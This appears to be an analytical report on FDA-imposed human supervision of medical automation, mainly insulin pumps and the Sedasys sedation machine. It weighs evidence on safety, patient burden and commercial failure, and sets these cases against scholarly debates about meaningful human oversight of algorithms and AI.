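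None of the 124 adults and adolescents had ketoacidosis or severe hypoglycemia during the three months. That is reassuring, but it amounts to only about 31 person-years of use, too little to rule out a rate of nearly 10 severe episodes per 100 person-years. The one-year study that the FDA ordered was a reasonable response.

The FDA lowered the age limit in two steps. On June 21, 2018, it extended the 670G to children aged 7 to 13 and ordered a new post-market study in that group. In the children's trial, investigators trained both children and parents, told them to do four to six finger-sticks a day, and required an adult to be with the child at night, according to *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*.

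On August 31, 2020, the FDA approved the MiniMed 770G for children as young as 2. It used the 670G's algorithm in a newer pump with Bluetooth. According to the FDA's *MiniMed 770G System* (2020), the agency gave the application priority status because no approved alternative existed for ages 2 to 6. Within four years, the FDA had gone from requiring Medtronic to warn against use in this age group in every advertisement to approving essentially the same system for it.

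The change only partly reverses the 2016 warning, which attributed the danger to the system's design and to the daily insulin requirement. Small children often need very little insulin, so age was partly a stand-in for dose. The 780G still requires a daily dose of at least 8 units, and now also has a maximum of 250.

The pace of approval also varied by device. In August 2025 the FDA extended the 780G's approval to adults with type 2 diabetes who need insulin, but still excluded children under 7. Kadiyala and colleagues report that a rival system, CamAPS FX, was already approved for use from age 1 and during pregnancy.

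### Why a third of wearers switched it off

Outside the trials, many people found supervising the 670G too much work. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 79 patients aged 9 to 61 who started on it at a Stanford clinic in 2017 and 2018. By three months, 22 had stopped using Auto Mode, and by a year 26 had, or 33 percent. The sample is small, so the true figure for similar people could be anywhere from about 23 to 44 percent, but Nefs cites other studies in which up to a third stopped within three to six months.

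Sixteen of the 26 gave sensor problems as their reason. Three had trouble getting supplies, three feared hypoglycemia, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports. Lal and colleagues name alarms and calibration as a major concern for patients, and Nefs also lists an unexpectedly high workload. Among 32 adults at an urban hospital serving low-income patients, 31 percent never turned Auto Mode on. Black and Hispanic patients were overrepresented in that group, despite having similar insurance and education to the rest.

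People who stopped went back to adjusting their own basal insulin, without the benefits found in the trials. In Lal and colleagues' study, HbA1c was better in patients who used Auto Mode more. Unlike a hospital, which can assign another nurse, a patient has no one to take over the supervision. A demanding supervision task can therefore make patients less safe, even if every part of it is sensible, because they can avoid it by turning off the automation with a button.

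Those who kept using automated systems did not always supervise them as the designers intended. Nefs describes users who forgot key tasks, lost practice at counting carbohydrate or felt anxious about managing alone if the system broke down. The FDA later described the same hazards of complacency and fading skill in its 2023 guidance. Other users trusted the machine too little. Some entered carbohydrate they had not eaten to make the pump give more insulin, which left false meals in the data clinicians review. Many were reluctant to tell their clinicians.

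### Fewer interruptions with the same sensor

The 780G shows that much of this burden came from the 670G's design. Medtronic changed the algorithm so it left automatic control less often and could give small correction boluses by itself, as often as every five minutes. In a trial of 157 people by Carlson and colleagues, participants spent an average of 94.9 percent of the time in closed loop, with 1.2 exits a week. The most common causes were the wearer turning it off (0.3 a week), a missed calibration (0.3) and an expired sensor (0.2). About a quarter of exits came between midnight and 6 a.m., so they were about as frequent at night as during the rest of the day.

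These figures make the 780G look a little better than it should in comparison with the 670G. More than half of the participants (82 of 157) had already used a hybrid system, and people who hated the work of using one had presumably stopped before then. A randomized trial compared the two more fairly by having 113 people aged 14 to 29 use each algorithm for 12 weeks, with the same pump and sensor. Nallicheri and colleagues report a time in range of 67 percent with the 780G's algorithm and 63 percent with the 670G's. Another review, *New closed-loop insulin systems*, adds that the newer algorithm produced fewer alerts.

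The sensor was the same Guardian Sensor 3 that had led so many of the Stanford patients to quit. Better software apparently made a mediocre sensor easier to live with, but the sensor still needed calibration. The better Guardian 4 sensor removed that requirement, though the 780G still uses any finger-stick result the wearer enters. In everyday use, Kadiyala and colleagues put time in automatic control at 63 to 90 percent for the 670G and 90 to 99 percent for the 780G and other later systems.

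The wearer's duties had different origins, and this affected how long they lasted:

| Duty | Main origin | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate two to four times a day | A weak sensor | Ended with a better sensor |
| Respond when the pump leaves Auto Mode | The algorithm's safety checks, often after a missed calibration | About once a week in the 780G trial |
| Do a finger-stick before changing treatment by hand | FDA-approved instructions, reflecting the sensor's limits | Still applies to the 780G in manual mode |
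| Enter carbohydrate before meals | Slow absorption of insulin | Still part of using the system |

The categories overlap somewhat because the FDA approved the design and its instructions together, so a calibration that the sensor needed also became part of what the agency had approved. Still, most of the complaints that led people to quit were about the first two rows of the table. Medtronic addressed those by improving the product, without the FDA having to decide that wearers could be trusted with less supervision. People rarely cited the agency's own restrictions, such as the age and dose limits, as reasons for stopping.

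### Systems that patients built themselves

Some patients had already gone around the approval process. In 2013, people with diabetes and their families, impatient with regulators, began sharing designs for homemade systems under the hashtag #WeAreNotWaiting. Their work produced OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop. Loop runs on an iPhone and adjusts basal insulin through a small radio device that connects the phone to the pump. At first it worked only with certain Medtronic pumps, because it relied on a security weakness that let them accept unsecured remote commands. By early 2020, orders for the radio device suggested that up to 9,000 people used Loop.

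In May 2019 the FDA warned patients and clinicians against diabetes devices it had not authorized, after a report that one patient's homemade system had delivered an overdose of insulin. One report shows that such harm can happen, but not how often. The best evidence on Loop's safety comes from *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021), which was enrolling new users in 2019. The study gave them no instructions on how to use Loop. Among 558 people aged 1 to 71, average time in range rose from 67 to 73 percent over six months, about as much as in trials of commercial systems.

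No participants had a confirmed case of ketoacidosis. Thirty-five had a total of 51 episodes of severe hypoglycemia, one of which the investigators' report attributes to Loop. The rate was 18.7 episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 181 in the three months before the study. The drop is probably exaggerated, because participants reported the earlier episodes from memory and the later ones in response to weekly messages. The rate during the study was higher than in trials of commercial systems, but some of those trials excluded people with recent severe episodes.

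The participants were also unusual. Seventy percent of those who gave their income lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year, and the participants' average HbA1c was already 6.8 percent. Another 241 people enrolled but did not qualify for the analysis, mostly because they supplied too little data. The results are evidence that motivated people with money and technical help can run such a system safely, but much weaker evidence about the patients who never turned on the 670G.

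Sixty-seven of the participants were under 7, at a time when the FDA had approved no automated system for that age. The agency's restrictions could not stop parents from building one at home. These parents chose to supervise and had learned in detail how the software worked, which may help explain why users of homemade systems tended to keep using them. Nefs cites a study of 874 such users in which only 5 percent reported stopping within a year.

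The nonprofit Tidepool planned to use the Loop study to support an application for a commercial version. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in 2023, making it the first open-source project to be cleared. Unauthorized use had thus produced the kind of evidence from everyday life that the FDA normally orders a company to collect after approval. A version of Tidepool's software now runs twiist, a system from Sequel Med Tech. Bellini (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that the FDA cleared twiist in October 2026 for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. In a 13-week trial of 307 such adults, time in range rose from 57 to 73 percent with no severe hypoglycemia.

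### What the most automated systems still require

As of late October 2026, automated insulin systems still relied on wearers to announce meals and exercise, according to Isaacs (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*. HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026) also lists sleep.

The iLet Bionic Pancreas is arguably the most automated of the authorized systems. According to Kadiyala and colleagues' comparison, it needs only the wearer's weight to start, while the others also need figures such as the usual daily insulin dose. The iLet then adapts its dosing by itself. Wearers announce a meal and its rough size instead of counting grams of carbohydrate. They also have less control, because the iLet offers only a few glucose targets and has no exercise mode. In its main trial of 326 people, time in range rose by 11 percentage points compared with usual care. The iLet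 group had ten episodes of severe hypoglycemia and the usual-care group had three, but the iLet group was about twice as large, so this is not good evidence of extra danger.

Medtronic is testing an algorithm called Vivera that may make meal announcements optional. In a first trial, 24 adults spent three weeks announcing every meal, three weeks announcing none and three weeks announcing when they liked. Bellini reports that their time in range was 82.3, 73.8 and 76.7 percent, respectively. They spent about two hours less in range each day when they announced no meals than when they announced every meal. Their result without announcements still matched the 73.8 percent that adults reached in the 670G trial while entering every meal and calibrating the sensor. The comparison is loose because the Vivera participants already had very good control, spending about 83 percent of their time in range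 on the 780G before the trial.

In October 2026, Brynn Marks of the charity Breakthrough T1D and colleagues published a proposed standard for a fully closed loop. As Isaacs describes it, such a system must work without requiring the wearer to announce meals or exercise. It must also keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half the time, with less than 1 percent of the time below 54. Trials must show that it reduces distress and improves quality of life for people who were struggling, without making things worse for those who were doing well. A wearer whose system met all these targets would still have to recognize when the tube under the skin had stopped delivering insulin.

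## Three readings of the supervision conditions

The FDA required an anesthesia professional in the building whenever a nurse used Sedasys, but it let people with diabetes supervise their own insulin pumps, even overnight. Conditions like the one on Sedasys have three common explanations. They may be sensible caution about a new machine, protection for a profession that stood to lose work, or a show of control by supervisors who have little of it. These views come mostly from separate debates. Doctors argued over propofol, while the scholars who doubt human oversight wrote mainly about aircraft, courts and AI.

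### Caution while the evidence came in

The American Society of Anesthesiologists bases its case more on the drug than on the machine. Sedation ranges from drowsiness to general anesthesia, and doctors can't always predict how deeply a dose will sedate a particular patient. No antidote reverses propofol. The society therefore wants every patient on propofol to receive the care given under deep sedation, even if staff plan only moderate sedation. Anyone who gives the drug without being an anesthesia professional should be able to "rescue" a patient who slips into general anesthesia, however briefly. That means correcting the patient's breathing, oxygen and blood pressure and returning the patient to the intended level of sedation. By this standard, the five Sedasys patients who reached general anesthesia in the main trial matter even though they came to no harm, because each briefly needed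 someone nearby with those skills.

Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists three objections the Society put to the FDA: that there was too little safety data, that the machine's measurements of oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide had limits, and that the machine could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness. The last is the most serious, because Sedasys could stop the propofol but could not lift a patient's jaw to open the airway or squeeze a breathing bag.

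Karen Sibert, an anesthesiologist at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, made the same point shortly after the approval. In *Sedasys for anesthesia* (Sibert, 2013), she asked who in the room could manage the airway until the patient recovered if oxygen fell and the machine stopped the drug. She thought the problem would be worse in upper endoscopy, where the scope takes up much of the mouth and throat. She also doubted that a busy clinic would keep to the limits on which patients could be sedated with the device. A scheduling error might put someone with sleep apnea or heart disease on the list, and a team under time pressure might not stop to call an anesthesiologist.

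Sibert did not object to the machine itself. She expected severe harm to be rare if clinics chose patients properly, and said that only time and larger studies would show how rare. This is close to the reasoning behind a conditional approval, in which the regulator allows the machine where help is near and keeps tracking how often harm occurs. In 2013 the realistic alternative to conditional approval was no machine at all, since the FDA had already denied the application once, though it had given Sedasys expedited review in 2008 because the device might offer a viable alternative to existing practice.

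In *The Price of Autonomy* (2024), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale makes a more general case for professional supervision. He separates technology that assists a professional from technology that replaces one. For example, prescribing software might warn a doctor that two drugs interact, or it might block the prescription with no override. If the warning is wrong, Pasquale would make an injured patient prove that the software's maker was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. If the software blocks the doctor, he would apply strict liability, under which the maker can owe compensation for a preventable injury even if it was not at fault.

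His reason is that medicine has long expected a competent person to stand between the technology and the patient, and taking that person away removes a protection. He expects data on how autonomous medical machines perform to be opaque and disputed, so buyers can't easily replace that protection with their own research. Negligence law may not replace it either. If a maker leaves a vulnerable group out of its data and people in that group are harmed, the maker could defend itself by showing that its machine met the standard of the doctors it replaced.

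Pasquale counts the on-site anesthesia professional as a secondary form of supervision, in which the expert waits nearby to take over. He describes Sedasys as a machine for assisting anesthesiologists, but its purpose was to let gastroenterology teams work without one at the bedside. Because it assisted the gastroenterology team by replacing the anesthesiologist, his distinction between assisting and replacing professionals doesn't settle which liability rule should have applied to it. He also limits his argument to places with enough professionals, and accepts that strict liability may be too harsh where a health system has no human alternative to offer.

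### Protection for anesthesiologists

The dispute over who may give propofol is older than Sedasys. In 2005 the American College of Gastroenterology asked the FDA to remove the label's warning that only people trained in general anesthesia should give the drug. According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA testifies before FDA on safe use of propofol* (2005), the only witnesses before the advisory committee were three anesthesiologists, who all defended the warning. One was the chief executive of a company that provided anesthesia management services. KevinMD's *Gastroenterologists and anesthesiologists are fighting over the use of propofol* (2006) relays an exchange in the press, in which the president of California's anesthesiology society said that gastroenterologists lacked the training, and gastroenterologists replied that anesthesiologists were protecting their turf.

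The gastroenterologist M. Brian Fennerty argued one side of NEJM's *Should Propofol Be Used for Routine Endoscopy?* (2009). He wrote that hospital anesthesia departments set the rules on sedation, and that most of them kept gastroenterologists from using propofol despite more than 500,000 documented cases in which nurses had given it safely under a gastroenterologist's supervision. He also criticized colleagues who got around the rules by bringing in an anesthesiologist for routine examinations, which he thought added an unjustified cost. He did not discuss Sedasys, but his figure makes its conditions harder to defend. If nurses had already given propofol safely without the machine, it seems odd to require an anesthesia professional in the building once they also had its monitors and lockouts.

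Nathan Williams, an anesthesiologist who gave propofol for 20 to 35 endoscopies a month, replied that "safe" looks less impressive once you check how low patients' oxygen fell and how often they needed help breathing. He reported using a mask to ventilate 1 to 2 percent of his own patients. An anonymous gastroenterologist responded that only two of more than 5,000 patients had needed this. Both figures are self-reported, and Williams admitted to sedating more aggressively than most nurses' protocols allow, so the comparison proves little. It does show that each side could argue that the other's patients were the ones in danger.

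Some anesthesiologists agreed with the gastroenterologists. In The Health Care Blog's *An anesthesiologist thinks out loud* (2013), one described a shortage of midazolam, the older sedative. A clinic that performed 100 colonoscopies a day did not want to postpone them, so the anesthesiologist's department sent two or three doctors there daily to give propofol instead, which added a couple of thousand dollars to each case. The anesthesiologist wrote that the clinic needed fully trained anesthesiologists because the profession's lobby had been very persuasive about keeping some drugs for its own doctors.

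Sedasys threatened this income. An anesthesiologist added $600 to $2,000 to the cost of a colonoscopy, while the machine would cost about $150 per procedure, according to *Anesthesiologists Battle Cost-Saving Colonoscopy Sedation Device* in Becker's ASC Review. On this reading, the FDA's on-site requirement removed most of the reason to buy the machine, because a hospital that met the requirement was already paying for the person the machine was supposed to replace.

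Anesthesiologists lobbied against Sedasys, according to a Washington Post story cited in the New Pittsburgh Courier's *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* (2015). Sibert wrote that the Society had tried to block approval and was now watching the machine's economic effect on the profession. Becker's ASC Review's *ASA forms ad hoc committee to repsond to FDA's approval of SEDASYS* reported that, after the FDA approved the device, the Society planned to meet Johnson & Johnson about supervision, training and the follow-up studies.

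The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the US National Science Foundation, later treated Sedasys as an example of failed innovation. Its *Case study* attributes the failure to a lack of demand and cites the Society's opposition, the small number of permitted procedures and the rule that only a clinician could increase the dose as causes. It concludes that companies should not develop products that need approval from experts or regulators without the input or support of those groups.

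The case study is a single table drawn largely from press articles, and it omits the condition that matters most to this reading, the on-site anesthesia professional. Its lesson also doesn't quite fit the case, because anesthesiologists were involved from the start. The machine's originator, Randy Hickle, was one, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Sedasys launches computer-assisted personalized sedation system*, and Sibert adds that a prominent Stanford anesthesiologist chaired the panel that guided its development. Despite all this advice, the company didn't have the support of the anesthesiologists' Society.

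Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, extends the argument to AI in *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?* (2026). A commentary in JAMA Surgery had proposed that surgeons lead the governance of AI in the operating room, and Singer replies that this would replace one set of insiders with another. He points to laws that limit what nurse practitioners may do, often with little evidence that patients benefit, and to laws that let established hospitals block new competitors. He would rather hold manufacturers liable for defects and clinicians for the decisions they control, publish results and failures, and let patients choose.

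However, patient choice works poorly for the kind of danger that worried the FDA, because a patient can't weigh a risk that nobody has measured yet. The profession's financial interest also doesn't show that its safety claims were false, and Johnson & Johnson had money at stake too. Anesthesiologists may have wanted to protect their incomes and still have been right that somebody in the room must know how to open an airway.

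### Supervisors who mainly absorb blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, and Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology in a similar way.

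One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots and the aircraft dropped its automatic protection against stalling. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

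American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under that standard, even though long periods of automated flight erode the skills a pilot needs to take over.

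Elish does not discuss Sedasys, but her argument applies easily to its extra-dose button. Suppose a nurse pressed it during a low-oxygen alarm and the patient stopped breathing. By the FDA's account, the machine would have displayed a warning and delivered the dose as designed. An investigator who compared the machine with its specifications would find no fault in it and would look for one in the nurse's actions. A person who wears an insulin pump is in an even worse position, because the wearer can be both injured and blamed.

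Operators do not always take the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that it had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. She expects operators to be more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public, and when they could see that something was wrong but were poorly placed to fix it. The second condition fits a sedation emergency fairly well.

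In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) asks whether human oversight works. He examined 41 policy documents and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, but an agency can comply by having someone approve every result without looking. Others leave the final decision to a person, but in studies, people often reject good algorithmic advice and accept bad advice. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They rely on measures such as explaining the algorithm's output, which in some experiments made people trust wrong answers more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

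Green thinks ineffective oversight is worse than useless, because it makes officials comfortable with tools they would otherwise question and moves responsibility down to frontline staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed sloppy detective work. Green wants agencies to justify in public both the algorithm and the human role, with evidence that the person improves the result, and to win approval before using either. He does not want simply to remove the humans, but where a decision needs little discretion and an algorithm has tested well, he would rely mostly on the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse.

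The FDA would struggle to meet that demand for evidence, since it cited no study showing that an anesthesia professional elsewhere on site would help. Green's evidence is a weaker argument against supervision by the bedside nurse. Much of it concerns people who judge predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and who may never learn whether they were right. A nurse watching the patient and the carbon dioxide trace can see within a minute that breathing has stopped.

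In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price explain why regulators keep making this mistake, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator notices that machines are fast but inflexible and that people are flexible but slow, and adds a person, hoping to get the best of both. The combination can just as easily produce slow decisions by a person who doesn't understand what the machine is doing. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to say what the person is for, and then to regulate the whole system, including its design, the training and the workplace.

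More recent legal writing turns this into a question of who should pay. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Nanda Min Htin, a lawyer who specializes in AI, imagines a hospital that buys an AI tool because it detects tumors from patterns no human can see. Htin argues that asking a doctor to verify the tool's findings is then asking for the impossible. Htin would require the hospital to design a workable role for the doctor, and the developer to prove that it followed recognized safety standards. The law article *Humans Outside the Loop* likewise proposes moving liability from the people who supervise AI to the people who create it.

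### Where the readings overlap

Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles for a human in the loop, and several of them could apply to the same anesthesia professional. Someone who corrects errors or takes over in an emergency does what the Society says is needed. A "warm body" is there to protect a job, and a "stand-in" is there to show that the regulator did something. Protecting a job requires only that the person be present. A condition written to protect a profession can therefore easily produce a supervisor who has little to do, so the second and third readings fit together well.

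The cautious and the skeptical also agree more than they might expect. Sibert asked who *in the room* could manage the airway, but the FDA required only that a specialist be on call in the building. The Society's preferred supervisor, a dedicated monitor who can rescue the patient, comes much closer to meaningful oversight. An anesthesiologist could thus object that the on-site condition is too weak, a gastroenterologist that it is too expensive, and Green that it is unproven, and all three could be right.

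Pasquale and Singer both want manufacturers to be liable for more of the harm their machines cause, but Pasquale wants to keep professional supervision, which Singer distrusts. Green shares Singer's worry about false reassurance but wants more review before anyone uses a system, while Singer wants less.

### Four questions that divide them

The readings lead to different expectations about what happened after approval, and about what AI regulators should learn from it.

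| | Justified caution | Protection of a profession | Appearance of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did Sedasys fail commercially? | Probably for reasons other than the conditions | The conditions and the profession's opposition | No particular expectation |
| Did the supervisors make patients safer? | Yes, in rare emergencies | Little, because the bedside team could cope | Little, because help would come too late |
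| Could the FDA lift the conditions? | Yes, once studies were reassuring | Only against the profession's resistance | Hard to say, if nobody defined what the supervisor should achieve |
| Do the cases resemble AI agents? | Yes, if a qualified person can step in | Yes, if an established profession helps write the rules | Yes, if the supervisor can't follow what the agent does |

The commercial question is more about how much the conditions hurt sales than about whether they were justified. Someone could believe that the on-site requirement made Sedasys fail commercially and still think the requirement was right, if it prevented enough harm. But if Sedasys also failed in hospitals that already had anesthesia professionals on duty, the requirement can't fully explain the failure.

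A low injury rate would fit all three readings, because the professionals may have prevented harm or there may have been little harm to prevent. More useful evidence would show how often the bedside team called for help, how quickly help came and whether it changed the outcome.

Whether a condition can be lifted depends partly on whether the regulator sets a lifting criterion, a result fixed in advance that would end the condition. Without one, a company can meet every request and then receive another. Becker's ASC Review's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* reports a similar complaint from Johnson & Johnson about the original rejection, that the FDA asked for a comparison group with anesthesiologists only after turning the machine down.

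The comparison with AI agents depends on what the supervisor has to do. A sedation team watches one patient, knows the main danger and has a standard way to treat it. Someone who supervises an AI agent may have to work out what the agent is doing before they can tell whether anything has gone wrong.

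## Why Sedasys failed commercially

Ethicon announced in March 2016 that it would stop selling Sedasys, less than three years after the FDA approved it. The four common explanations are the requirement for an anesthesia professional on site, resistance from anesthesiologists, the way American insurers pay for sedation, and the machine's limits. If the on-site requirement caused a useful product to fail, regulators should count that as a drawback of such requirements, but if the payment system was the cause, the failure is much weaker evidence about the effects of supervision.

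### A launch in four hospitals

Two years after its approval, only four American hospitals were using Sedasys, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015). The record of an FDA recall from the same month as the article is consistent with that count. The copy published by the journalists' consortium ICIJ, *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, lists Ohio, Rhode Island, Texas and Washington among the places that had received the machine. Only Virginia Mason, the Seattle hospital, used it on a large scale.

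*Automation and Anesthesia* (Ready, 2015) reported that Ethicon owned the machines at Virginia Mason and charged the hospital about $50 a case. Newspapers gave a price of $150 to $200. Virginia Mason may have had a discount as an early customer, but none of these sources explains the difference.

At $50 a case, even the best customer brought Ethicon little revenue. In its first year, Virginia Mason used Sedasys for 2,677 colonoscopies, 926 upper endoscopies and 426 combined sessions. If each session counted as one case, Ethicon earned about $200,000 from seven machines. To bring in $50 million a year, it would have needed roughly 250 hospitals this busy at $50 a case, or more than 80 at $150.

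The small number of hospitals is an imperfect measure of demand, because the company chose to start slowly. The Americus Times-Recorder called the launch deliberately cautious, and the FDA's advisory panel had asked for a controlled one. Still, *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*, in Becker's ASC Review, relays a company insider's remark that sales had not taken off as Johnson & Johnson expected.

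Ethicon said it was leaving the business to put its money into "high growth and strategic portfolio opportunities", according to a statement quoted in Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. Johnson & Johnson had recently announced a restructuring that would cut about 3,000 jobs from its device business. Lin and colleagues, the Virginia Mason team, presumed that the company could not project a profit from the technology. They were outside the company but fairly well informed, since five of them had been consultants for Sedasys.

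### What the hospital gained

Virginia Mason was happy with Sedasys. Patients woke sooner. Lin and colleagues report that overtime among recovery-room staff fell by 32 percent, saving more than $14,000 a month, even though the unit was doing more procedures. The nurses were anxious at first but became the machine's strongest supporters.

The saving from lower overtime was about $168,000 a year, or $42 a session, slightly less than the $50 that Ethicon charged. Lin and colleagues don't say whether they had already subtracted this fee. If they hadn't, the saving didn't quite cover it.

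A hospital could gain more by fitting in extra patients. At ProMedica Toledo Hospital in Ohio, another of the four users, a vice president who had championed the purchase thought each colonoscopy room could add two or three procedures to its usual 15 a day. That would be worth much more than the overtime, but only if the hospital had patients waiting and doctors free to see them.

### What an on-site anesthesiologist costs

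The on-site requirement was easy to meet in a hospital that already had anesthesia professionals on duty. At the University of Colorado Hospital, for example, one anesthesiologist usually oversees three or four assistants or nurse anesthetists in the endoscopy unit, according to *Operational outcomes of propofol sedation versus fentanyl, midazolam and diphenhydramine sedation*. But a freestanding clinic that had always relied on nurses to sedate patients with midazolam would have had to bring in an anesthesia professional.

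A rough calculation of the difference uses Toledo's 15 procedures per room, the press-reported device price of $150, and an anesthesiologist's daily pay. The Americus Times-Recorder gave the median anesthesiologist salary as $277,000, or $1,108 a day over an assumed 250 working days. The calculation assumes that one Sedasys room takes up 5 percent of a hospital anesthesiologist's day, and that a clinic has to pay for the whole day.

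| Setting | Procedures a day | Added anesthesia cost per procedure | With the $150 device fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with an anesthesiologist already on duty | 15 | $4 | $154 |
| Freestanding clinic, four busy rooms | 60 | $18 | $168 |
| Freestanding clinic, one busy room | 15 | $74 | $224 |
| Freestanding clinic, one quiet room | 6 | $185 | $335 |

These figures leave out benefits, malpractice insurance and holiday cover, so the real cost to a clinic would be higher. A nurse anesthetist would also have met the requirement, probably at lower cost. Either way, the burden falls mainly on small clinics. Most American hospitals that perform surgery could have met the requirement without hiring anyone, yet very few of them adopted the machine.

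Even for the clinic with one busy room, $224 is well below the press-reported $600 to $2,000 for an anesthesiologist, so the requirement didn't eliminate the machine's cost advantage in a busy clinic. The problem was that someone other than the clinic usually paid for the anesthesiologist.

### Who paid and who saved

Anesthesia professionals could bill separately for sedating a patient. Gastroenterologists who directed a nurse to give moderate sedation generally could not, because Medicare and Medicaid treated that sedation as part of the examination. At $600 per patient, the low figure in press reports, an anesthesiologist who gave propofol to 15 patients could bill $9,000 for the day. An anesthesiologist who waited down the hall while nurses used Sedasys on the same number of patients would bill nothing, and the clinic would owe Ethicon $2,250.

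The insurer, or a patient with a large deductible, would get most of the saving from Sedasys. Virginia Mason paid the device fee itself instead of charging patients. Lin and colleagues concluded that endoscopy practices had "significant financial incentives" to keep using propofol given by anesthesia professionals, so few would invest in a machine. They hoped for bundled payment, where an insurer pays one price for the whole colonoscopy. A practice that spends $224 on sedation rather than $600 would then keep the difference.

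The best evidence that payment affects sedation comes from the Veterans Health Administration, a government system that doesn't depend on billing for each service. *Endoscopist-Directed Sedation Rarely Fails* (2021) reports that only 4.1 percent of its routine endoscopies between 2009 and 2013 involved an anesthesia professional. In American outpatient colonoscopy, by contrast, the share rose from 16.7 percent in 2006 to 58.1 percent in 2015, according to *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*. Veterans are mostly men and differ from other patients in many ways, and their hospitals may have had fewer anesthesiologists to spare. But those hospitals had more patients who drank heavily or had used opioids long-term, which doctors often give as reasons to call an anesthesiologist, so medical need is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

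The same study also suggests that Sedasys would have struggled even without those incentives, because standard sedation rarely fails. Among 302,247 procedures with standard sedation at veterans' hospitals that could provide anesthesia care, only 313 failed so clearly that the patient had a repeat with an anesthesia professional within three months. This count misses patients who were miserable but got through the examination, and those who never came back. The study notes that even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be about 1 percent of procedures.

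Sedasys was therefore hard to sell in both kinds of health system. Clinics that wanted propofol had good reason to let an anesthesiologist give it when insurers paid separately for anesthesia. Hospitals that had to stay within a budget could use midazolam, which was cheap and nearly always good enough. The natural customer was a hospital like Virginia Mason, which wanted propofol for its patients, was short of anesthesiologists and was willing to bear the cost of the machine.

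### Anesthesiologists as gatekeepers

Anesthesiologists had lobbied against approval, but the Americus Times-Recorder reported that their professional society dropped its outright opposition once approval looked likely and pushed for restrictive guidelines instead. Ready adds that the society issued guidelines in 2014 without endorsing the device. One chair of its Sedasys committee told the newspaper he didn't see the device as a threat to the specialty.

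Resistance inside hospitals probably mattered more by then. Otto Lin, who led the Virginia Mason research, told Ready that the hospital's anesthesiologists supported Sedasys because they could not keep up with demand. He doubted the hospital could have adopted it against their wishes. In Toledo, the vice president had to overcome staff objections. Two prominent hospitals, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and Yale's in New Haven, had no plans to use the machine. Kirk Shelley, the Yale anesthesiologist who told Ready this, thought Sedasys was a step forward but said that if he ran a hospital, he would "let the others innovate around me". His comment sounds more like ordinary caution about a new product than a campaign against it.

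The on-site requirement strengthened the anesthesiologists' position. A hospital could use Sedasys only if an anesthesia professional was ready to respond, so it needed cooperation from the department whose work the machine would reduce. The requirement could give anesthesiologists something close to a veto even if it cost the hospital almost nothing in salaries.

When the machine was withdrawn, Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* cited the society's campaign as one reason for slow sales, but it doesn't identify a hospital that declined Sedasys because of the campaign. The two hospitals that overcame or avoided resistance also don't show how many others failed to. Opposition is hard to separate from payment, because anesthesiologists who gave propofol had professional and financial reasons to prefer the existing arrangement.

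### The machine's own limits

*Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, a review by two anesthesiologists, argues that Sedasys failed because it could lower the dose on its own but not raise it, because its dosing was too slow for brief upper endoscopies, and because moderate sedation did not satisfy patients or doctors. Before the machine came into regular use, Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, had already warned that examinations often require deep sedation and that the machine might even raise costs.

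The complaint about speed is convincing. The wait after fentanyl and the loading dose together took about six minutes. *Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation for Esophagogastroduodenoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2019), a study of upper endoscopy at Virginia Mason, reports an average examination time of 6.6 minutes, so preparing the patient could take almost as long as the procedure. In the same study, 15 of 926 patients (1.6 percent) became markedly agitated because they were too lightly sedated, compared with 4 of 2,677 (0.1 percent) in colonoscopy. But 99 percent of the upper endoscopies succeeded, and patients recovered about 20 minutes sooner than with the older drugs. The machine worked, but it was a poor fit for a clinic that wanted to get through many short examinations.

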